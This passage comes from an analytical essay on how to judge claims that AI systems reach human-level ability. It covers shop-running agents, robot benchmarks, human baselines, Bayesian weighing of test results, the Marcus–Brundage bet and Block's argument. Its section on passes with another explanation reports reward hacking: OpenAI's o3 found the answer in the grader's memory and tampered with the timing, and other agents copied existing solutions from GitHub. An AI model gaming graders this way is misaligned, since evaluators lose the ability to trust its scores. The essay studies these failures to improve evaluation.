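Claudius also got an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder reports that direct discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, although Seymour had trouble asserting its authority. The models, software and locations also changed, so the profits may not be due to Seymour. Running the new models without Seymour for a month would have helped separate the causes.

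Profit is an attractive measure because a well-formatted report can't make customers buy things. But it depends on what the accounts include. A shop that sells its stock for $300 a month more than it paid only breaks even if restocking takes 15 hours at $20 an hour, and the bill for running the model then puts it at a loss. An employer comparing Claudius with a human shopkeeper would need to count both costs.

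Profit can also hide mistakes that would worry an owner. According to an unofficial summary of the second phase, also titled *Project Vend*, Claudius wanted to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, when California's minimum wage was $16.50, and wrongly accepted that an election had given the shop a new chief executive. Paying an illegal wage could land a small shop in court, which is a more serious problem than a week of thin margins.

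Andon Labs has since moved on to a café. The Executive Brief describes AI agents that hire staff, manage supplies and pass government labour inspections without a human decision-maker. A lead agent acts as chief executive, while others handle purchasing, customers and logistics. If this description is right, passing an inspection is a clear advance on the $10 guard. But a café can comply with labour law and still lose money, so its financial accounts would be more useful evidence. People still do the physical work, so the division of labour hasn't changed much.

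### Fetching the butter

Robots need both planning and dexterity. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the division between the two back to SayCan, a Google system from 2022. Its language model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant getting a rag and then going to the spill, but it needed other software to move the robot. Dexterity was the bigger obstacle. In 2023, Google further trained a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to turn a camera image and a request into gripper positions. Roboticists call this a vision-language-action model, and many robots now use one for movement and a general language model for planning.

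*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the planner on its own. In the Loop, an AI newsletter, describes the robot as essentially a Roomba robot vacuum. It could drive, turn, dock at its charger, take photos and send Slack messages. Its job was to fetch a block of butter from another room. The benchmark divides this into steps such as finding the delivered packages, working out which one contains butter, noticing that the person who asked for it has moved, and waiting for that person to confirm they have taken the butter.

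The best models scored 40%, and people averaged 95%. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, had the most trouble with planning multi-stage routes and with social understanding. Clumsiness can't explain a gap this large, because the robot had nothing to grip and needed only simple driving commands. Models with extra training in reasoning about physical surroundings did no better.

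Nearly any adult can fetch butter from the next room, so this was good evidence that the models of October 2025 were not human-level in Legg's sense. It is much weaker evidence about current models. Another test from Anthropic shows roughly how much can change in less than a year.

In August 2025, Anthropic had two teams of employees without robotics expertise try to make a robot dog perform various tasks. The team that could use Claude Opus 4.1 got more done. Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7, which worked without human help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest team on all the tasks the teams had completed.

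The last task was to write a program to make the robot dog fetch a beach ball by itself. Claude got the dog behind the ball but couldn't control it well enough to bring the ball back. Anthropic notes that the employees who reached this task also failed, while a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded. Whether Claude was "human-level" at this task therefore depends on whether it is compared with novices or with that researcher.

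Much of the speed advantage probably came from writing code, so we can't infer from the result how Opus 4.7 would have done at delivering butter. Its successors may well be better at planning routes. I expect social understanding to improve more slowly, given how often agents on CoworkerBench failed the checks on discretion.

 A rerun would be cheap, since it takes little more than a robot vacuum and a block of butter.

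### GPT-6 Astra with a robot arm

Within days of GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, the startup RoboCurve had it control a robot arm. RoboCurve builds tests of what AI models can do with real robots, and its profile at the investor Y Combinator says that whoever builds the trusted measure of robot capability will become the reference for the field. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*, reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but solved a precision puzzle only twice. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, adds that the puzzle involved fitting a round piece into its recess and that Astra also had 20 attempts at it.

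| Task | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| Fit a round piece into its recess | 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |

Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of each rate, but the intervals are so far apart that luck can't explain the difference.

Astra used the camera images to choose where the gripper should go, and a standard calculation called inverse kinematics converted that position into joint angles. This is accurate enough for a bowl, where an error of a centimetre makes no difference, but a puzzle piece has to line up almost exactly. A person can feel the piece catch on the rim and wiggle it until it drops in. A model that sends only positions cannot directly control how hard the gripper pushes. The 10% score therefore measures the model, camera, arm and control software together, much as a score on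 an office task measures a model and its harness.

### Is the model or the robot at fault?

The best way to find the weak part of a system is to change one component and keep the rest the same. The robotics company XDOF has come close to doing this with Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks that a real two-armed robot attempts 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%. The new model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

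If XDOF used the same robots and control software both times, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes came from a better model, and the hardware was already capable of them. This doesn't show what went wrong with RoboCurve's puzzle, but it makes the robot's limits a less convincing explanation for failures in general.

The data company Toloka tested GPT-6 Astra with two methods of controlling a robot (Toropov 2026, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*). When Astra chose the movements based on what it saw, it succeeded 90% of the time on a test of selecting objects, compared with 30% for a conventional control system. When it could only pick from a menu of ready-made movements with text descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time, even though that test was easier. A tester who had tried only the menu might have concluded that Astra was very bad at controlling robots.

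In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested a model on a wider range of machines, including a robot arm, a simulated humanoid and a real robot dog. They varied the controls from direct motor commands to much more general instructions, and success again depended on how they connected the model to the robot.

The model itself is slow. Williams reports that Astra has to stop for seconds at a time to think about its next movement. That does little harm when a block is lying on a table, but a walking robot would fall over. 机器之心 describes a trial in which Astra tried to control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second and lasted five seconds. At that rate, a model that thinks for two seconds misses 100 commands. Yale doctoral student Haoxiang You told Williams that Astra is currently "not very useful" for robotics, though its abilities had "kind of shocked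 people".

Astra's brief first place on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, was part of the shock. It ranked ahead of specialised models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, still doubts that general models will take over robotics, because they are slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on board a robot. A fast local model could react to sudden changes while a general model does the planning. A tester would then have to decide whether the claim of human-level ability applies to the general model or to the pair.

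### Housework in simulation

Testing in simulation removes some of the uncertainty about hardware, because a simulated robot has no worn gears or loose cables. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of ten tasks for a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then makes ten scored attempts, each in a new room with a different layout. The test rewards learning from practice, which most of the office tests don't measure.

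GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71.0 points out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. These scores include partial credit. Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts, Fable 43 and Sol 41.

The results varied widely by task. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal on every attempt at the navigation task. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the drum. Another task, pouring water through a coffee dripper without spilling more than 5%, covers a small part of Wozniak's coffee test.

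Some of these failures may come from the simulation. Cloth is difficult to simulate, and three simulated fingers may be poorly suited to picking up a sock. GPT-6.2 Astra's success with a real T-shirt suggests that it can handle at least some soft objects. Dishes are rigid, however, so the dishwasher result is harder to attribute to the simulation.

These gaps may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and counts the tasks on which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts. Their share grew from 17% to 25% over a whole year, then reached 43% only three months later. On precision tasks, the kind Astra failed in RoboCurve's test, the leading system's odds of beating π0, an older robot model, showed no measurable improvement in that year and then rose 21-fold. This does not mean the system succeeds 21 times as often.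 Playground, which sells evaluations, acknowledges that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

### Does human-level intelligence require physical skill?

Most people use their hands at work, and everyone who lives independently has to cook, wash and carry things. A system that can do none of this would fail Nilsson's employment test. It cannot do a large part of what people do, and calling it "human-level" tends to obscure this.

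Physical Intelligence also argues that physical skill is a form of intelligence. Nobody can teach a robot to make a sandwich by telling it to pick up the knife, the company points out, because the robot doesn't know how to hold one and people can't explain how they do it. The skill feels easy because we have no conscious access to it. The company builds robot models, so it has an interest in this view, but the test results give the view some support. AI systems proved new theorems before they could reliably load a dishwasher, which suggests that loading a dishwasher takes more intelligence than we assume.

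The main argument against requiring dexterity for human-level intelligence is that someone paralysed from the neck down can't put a plate in a rack but is no less intelligent for it. The requirement would absurdly imply that this person lacks human-level intelligence. The argument also applies to people who have never had the use of their hands, so it can't be answered by saying that a paralysed person still remembers how to move.

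This argument seems right, but it excuses only a lack of physical skill. A paralysed person can tell a helper which plate goes where, see that a cup is about to tip over, and realise that whoever wanted the butter has left the room. Butter-Bench tests abilities of this kind, which don't require hands. A claim to the full range of human cognitive abilities should therefore cover understanding and planning in physical surroundings, but it need not cover the ability to grip things steadily.

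Claims about work are different, because a roof repair has economic value whether or not it takes intelligence. Anyone who wants to exclude physical jobs can say so, as Mollick does.

A fairer test of intelligence would give a person and a model the same robot, with the same camera images, controls and delay between moves. If the person fits RoboCurve's puzzle piece into place 18 times out of 20 and the model does so only twice, the model is the weak part. If the person also succeeds only twice, the arm is the weak part and the tester needs a better one.

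## What a pass or a failure proves

Psychologists who compare adults with infants or animals try to make their tests fair to both, because a creature can know more than its behaviour shows. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who test machines should take the same care.

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, contrasts a system's performance with its competence, meaning its underlying knowledge. Babies expect objects to fall, since they stare longer at one that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, but they still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. In other cases, the failure remains after researchers remove a possible obstacle. Chimpanzees that grow up near people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language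 to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

A machine's failure can be partly due to the answer format, as it was when image-recognition networks labeled certain abstract patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. No person would do this, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "none of these". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such a list, the participants agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

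Another difference seemed more fundamental. Nine networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone could find no handicap that explained it. Other researchers concluded that networks of this type, which pass information in only one direction, without feedback, could not learn such relations efficiently. A year later, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning. The nine networks did fail, but their failure was weak evidence about what other networks of the same type could learn.

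### Failures with another explanation

Testers often underestimate a system because they give it too few tools. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from the harnesses Claude Code and Codex, not from better models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used neither harness in its tests, so its results could have missed some of the improvement. It is hard to say how much because Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, alongside a major update to Claude Code.

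A small budget can have the same effect. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read. The hardest programs had about 100,000 lines of code, and the best systems did not finish them with budgets of up to about a billion tokens. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, guessed that they would succeed with larger budgets. A tester can check this by raising the budget in steps. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the test has not found the system's limit.

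A poor prompt can be very hard to notice. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, Davis describes an experiment in which he and Gary Marcus accidentally left a blank space at the end of a line. The extra space made GPT-3, a model from 2020, fail a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. Current models are much less sensitive to such errors.

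### Passes with another explanation

The most obvious way for an AI to pass a test without the ability being tested is to look up the answer. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), coding agents worked on problems that human developers had already solved in public projects. Several agents found the human solution on GitHub, which hosts the code. METR noticed and excluded those attempts.

A model may pass a test because it saw the questions during training. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new questions to match GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little or no drop.

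Some systems cheat. In June 2025, METR reported that the newest models were getting impossibly high scores on some of its tasks by exploiting the scoring. OpenAI's o3, for example, was supposed to write a faster program but instead wrote code that found the correct answer in the grader's memory and interfered with the timing.

Developers can also publish only their best attempt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that before Meta released Llama 4, it privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. If all 27 had been equally good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average. Some versions were probably better than others, though, so only part of the winner's lead would have been luck.

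Finally, a system may use a clue the test's makers didn't know about. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, an essay sceptical of the headline in its title, describes a program that recognised skin cancer in photographs partly by looking for a ruler, which photos of harmless growths were less likely to include. Davis describes a similar flaw in a language test where programs had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Programs could often get the answer from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the contradictions had tended to add a "not".

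### How far one result should change a belief

The strength of a result depends on how often a system without the ability would produce it. Bayes' theorem puts this in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the chance of the result if the system is human-level and *q* is the chance of the same result if it is not.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is at least as good at bookkeeping as practising bookkeepers. The numbers in this example are invented. A system that good would pass the test 90% of the time, since even good bookkeepers make mistakes. If a worse system would pass 60% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raises the tester's belief from 50% to only 60%. If a worse system would pass 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and raises the tester's belief to 90%.

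How much a failure proves also depends on how often the lesser system fails. If we start out 50% confident that we are testing the better system, which fails 10% of the time, a failure lowers that confidence to 20% when the lesser system fails 40% of the time, and to 10% when it fails 90% of the time.

The tester can also allow for a faulty test. The last two rows of this table start from the stricter test and add one problem each:

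| Test | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A lesser system passes 60% of the time | 60% | 20% |
| A lesser system passes 10% of the time | 90% | 10% |
| The same, with a 30% chance that the harness breaks and any system fails | 90% | 28% |
| The same, with a 20% chance that the answers leaked and any system passes | 77% | 10% |

A possible fault in the test harness makes a failure less informative but doesn't weaken a pass, because the system couldn't have passed unless the harness worked. If a benchmark's answers are online, that is a reason to discount high scores on it, but not low ones.

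People can agree on all of this and still disagree about the system because they started with different estimates. After a pass on the stricter test, someone who gave the claim a 10% chance of being true would raise that to 50%, while someone who started at 90% would go to 99%. More tests would bring them closer together, but only if the tests differ. Raising a 50% estimate above 90% takes six independent passes on the easier test. Six versions of the same question could provide much less evidence, because a system that has memorised one answer or found one shortcut may pass them all.

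The pass rate of systems below human level is the hardest number to find. One way to estimate it is to give the test to programs that nobody considers human-level, as Jones and Bergen did when they included ELIZA in their Turing test.

### Why human scores mislead

An exam for bookkeepers works because people who can't keep books rarely pass it. Davis's main warning is that a machine may pass an exam without having the abilities that a pass implies in a person. He contrasts a question from a New York school exam, about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, with the question "Is it possible to fold a watermelon?" No exam asks the second question, because any pupil who understands melting already knows the answer. A program of the time, however, might have answered the first correctly and been unable to answer the second.

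Current models answer such questions far better than the models Davis was writing about, but his reasoning still applies. Exams also rarely reward a candidate for admitting ignorance, so a high score doesn't show that a system knows when to stop and ask. And an exam is too short to catch rare catastrophic mistakes. If a system makes one in every 10,000 cases, a test of 100 questions will miss the problem about 99% of the time.

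Comparisons can also be unfair to the machine. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", a term the philosopher Cameron Buckner introduced for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Assuming that professionals would score 100% on Agents' Last Exam would be an example.

A human baseline is an unreliable standard for judging a machine if it is measured poorly. Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines for a 2025 position paper, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, and found weaknesses in how researchers collected and reported them. A study may test too few people, choose people with the wrong skills or have them work under worse conditions than the machine. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without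 getting tired, so a long session disadvantages only the humans. People also bring outside knowledge to a task and can't set it aside.

A human baseline can be too low or too high. CoworkerBench's is low because it comes from hurried newcomers, and ARC-AGI-3's is high because it counts only the people who finished each level. Before relying on a comparison with people, a reader should find out who they were, what they were told, how long they had and whether anyone dropped the worst scores.

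### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A 2025 METR study measured how much a result can change when experts rather than a program judge the work. It used 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task, and METR ran the tests that the human developers had written for their own solutions. The agent's work passed all the tests 38% of the time.

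METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's submissions, including four that had passed. None could be added to the project without changes. All 15 had at least three of five kinds of problem, such as missing documentation, untidy formatting or too few tests of their own. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four that passed. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent's work could still have saved time, depending on how long it took to review. Four is also a tiny sample. Even if half of such passes were usable, there would be about a 6% chance of finding none among four.

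METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a much stronger study. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A system solves each problem by submitting a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project accepts, from three of the projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests.

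The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68% of them. A human baseline matters because anyone who assumed that accepted human work would always pass would have set the standard too high. METR divided the models' scores by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted got an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores still averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones. Without it, the gap would have been 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

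METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 patches, the 95% confidence interval around the 68% baseline runs from 54% to 80%. The model's adjusted score of 50% could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 63%, even if its own acceptance rate were exactly right.

Some patches failed only because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke existing code or didn't solve the problem. The move from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Claude models. The reason a patch failed matters to an employer, since a style problem might take minutes to fix but an undetected bug could cause a serious failure.

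According to *Are LLMs not getting better?*, the change of standard also shortens the models' time horizon at a 50% success rate from 50 minutes to 8 minutes.

METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human patches. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, so the gap may be quite different for current models.

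Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests for one particular change, and these may fail a patch that solves the problem in another way. METR looked for such errors in 27 of the problems and found one. For this benchmark, then, a pass was a much less reliable guide to a maintainer's opinion than a failure. AI reviewers would be cheaper than maintainers, but the Remote Labor Index shows that AI graders can accept far too much.

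### Moving the standard

AI developers often complain that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. People once treated skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, but stopped after a machine won. The same may happen with Turing's test, and with ARC-AGI-3 now that Astra scores nearly perfectly on it.

Critics are sometimes right to change their minds about what a test proves. Deep Blue's victory showed that people had badly underestimated the probability that a system below human level would pass a test of chess. It would be unreasonable to keep treating chess as proof just because someone once said it was. ARC Prize, however, did not change its standard after Astra's success, since it had given the same warning about ARC-AGI-3 at launch.

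A critic who never says what test would be sufficient can reject any result. A company can also announce AGI and then choose a definition its system meets. One remedy for both problems is to agree on the tasks, the threshold and the judges before anyone knows the outcome.

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, did this on 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expects rapid progress. He wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

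| Who could be expected to do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
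| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to expect to come out ahead. But both have promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the bet decides only who chooses the charities.

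The rules address several problems that make other tests hard to interpret. A system may be somewhat tailored to a task, but ten separate systems don't count. The judges can allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, so a small budget is unlikely to cause a failure. They can also decide that a task is feasible even if nobody has tried it. For the proofs, a later clarification requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

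Readers of Marcus and Brundage noticed that the bet doesn't say how often a system has to succeed, so a single legal brief that happened to contain no invented cases might count. The judges have broad discretion and could require more than one success, but then the result would depend on a standard they set later.

Another objection was that hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. But a system that matched most experts at most intellectual work could still fall short of eight, so a win for Marcus would be only weak evidence that AI had not reached that level.

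The bet has more than a year left, and the judges may take months to decide after that. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but that forecast is too old to indicate the current odds. Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

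Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for part of the video-game task, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones and have no time pressure. The proofs suit current models because a computer can check the answer. The book and the screenplay may decide the bet, since they depend on the judges' taste. If the judges reject both, Brundage needs all eight of the others. Even with an independent 90% chance on each, he would have only a 43% chance of winning.

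In March 2025, another sceptic, the mathematician Daniel Litt, mocked predictions that AI would soon be better than people at everything. The discussion led to a similar bet, on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026. Because he had committed himself in advance, he couldn't easily dismiss such a paper as unimportant.

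### Block's argument that behaviour is not enough

Some philosophers doubt that any test of behaviour could establish intelligence. Ned Block made the best-known argument for this view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test by looking up its answers. Programmers have stored a sensible reply to every opening remark a judge could type, then to everything the judge could type next, and so on until the hour is over. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the stored reply.

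Block's machine looks up ready-made answers. Its conversation is as sensible as a person's, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, two systems can behave identically when only one is intelligent, so intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Block denies that looking up an answer is enough, but he doesn't require the process to resemble human thought.

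A common reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Even if a judge could make only 1,000 different remarks at each turn, a 20-turn conversation could go 10⁶⁰ ways, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Block accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because he is arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to behave sensibly, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

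That answer works against the definition but doesn't support doubts about a real test result. A tester wants to know what probably caused a pass, and an impossible machine can't have caused it. Stuart Shieber argues similarly in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that passing a long enough test is strong evidence of intelligence if we assume a limit on the machine's size, which physics makes very reasonable. Behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence without being the same thing, just as a fever can be evidence of an infection.

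Another reply is that the machine's answers do show intelligence, because someone had to write them. Block agrees, but says the intelligence belongs to the programmers, just as the intelligence in a remark heard over a two-way radio belongs to the person speaking.

A more radical reply is to accept that the machine is intelligent. On this view, if it would respond sensibly to anything anyone could say, it is prejudice to disqualify it for working in an unfamiliar way. This is harder to accept for a machine whose list ends after an hour. It would have nothing to say in the 61st minute, which suggests that it never had the general ability it seemed to show. Extending the list would only postpone the problem, because any finite list runs out.

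Unlike Block's machine, real systems can't store every conversation, but they can memorise the answers to a particular test. New or private questions are a good defence against this. They are less effective against shortcuts like the ruler in the skin-cancer photos, which also work on new examples from the same source. To find a shortcut, a tester has to change the conditions or look at how the system reaches its answers.

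This is one reason Marcus complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how Astra works, which he said left him less confident about what the model can and can't do. Block's question matters less for a claim about work than for a claim about intelligence. A client who orders a ring with a marquise-cut stone gets the same ring whether or not the designer understands jewellery. But the client has good reason to ask about that understanding before ordering something the designer has never made.
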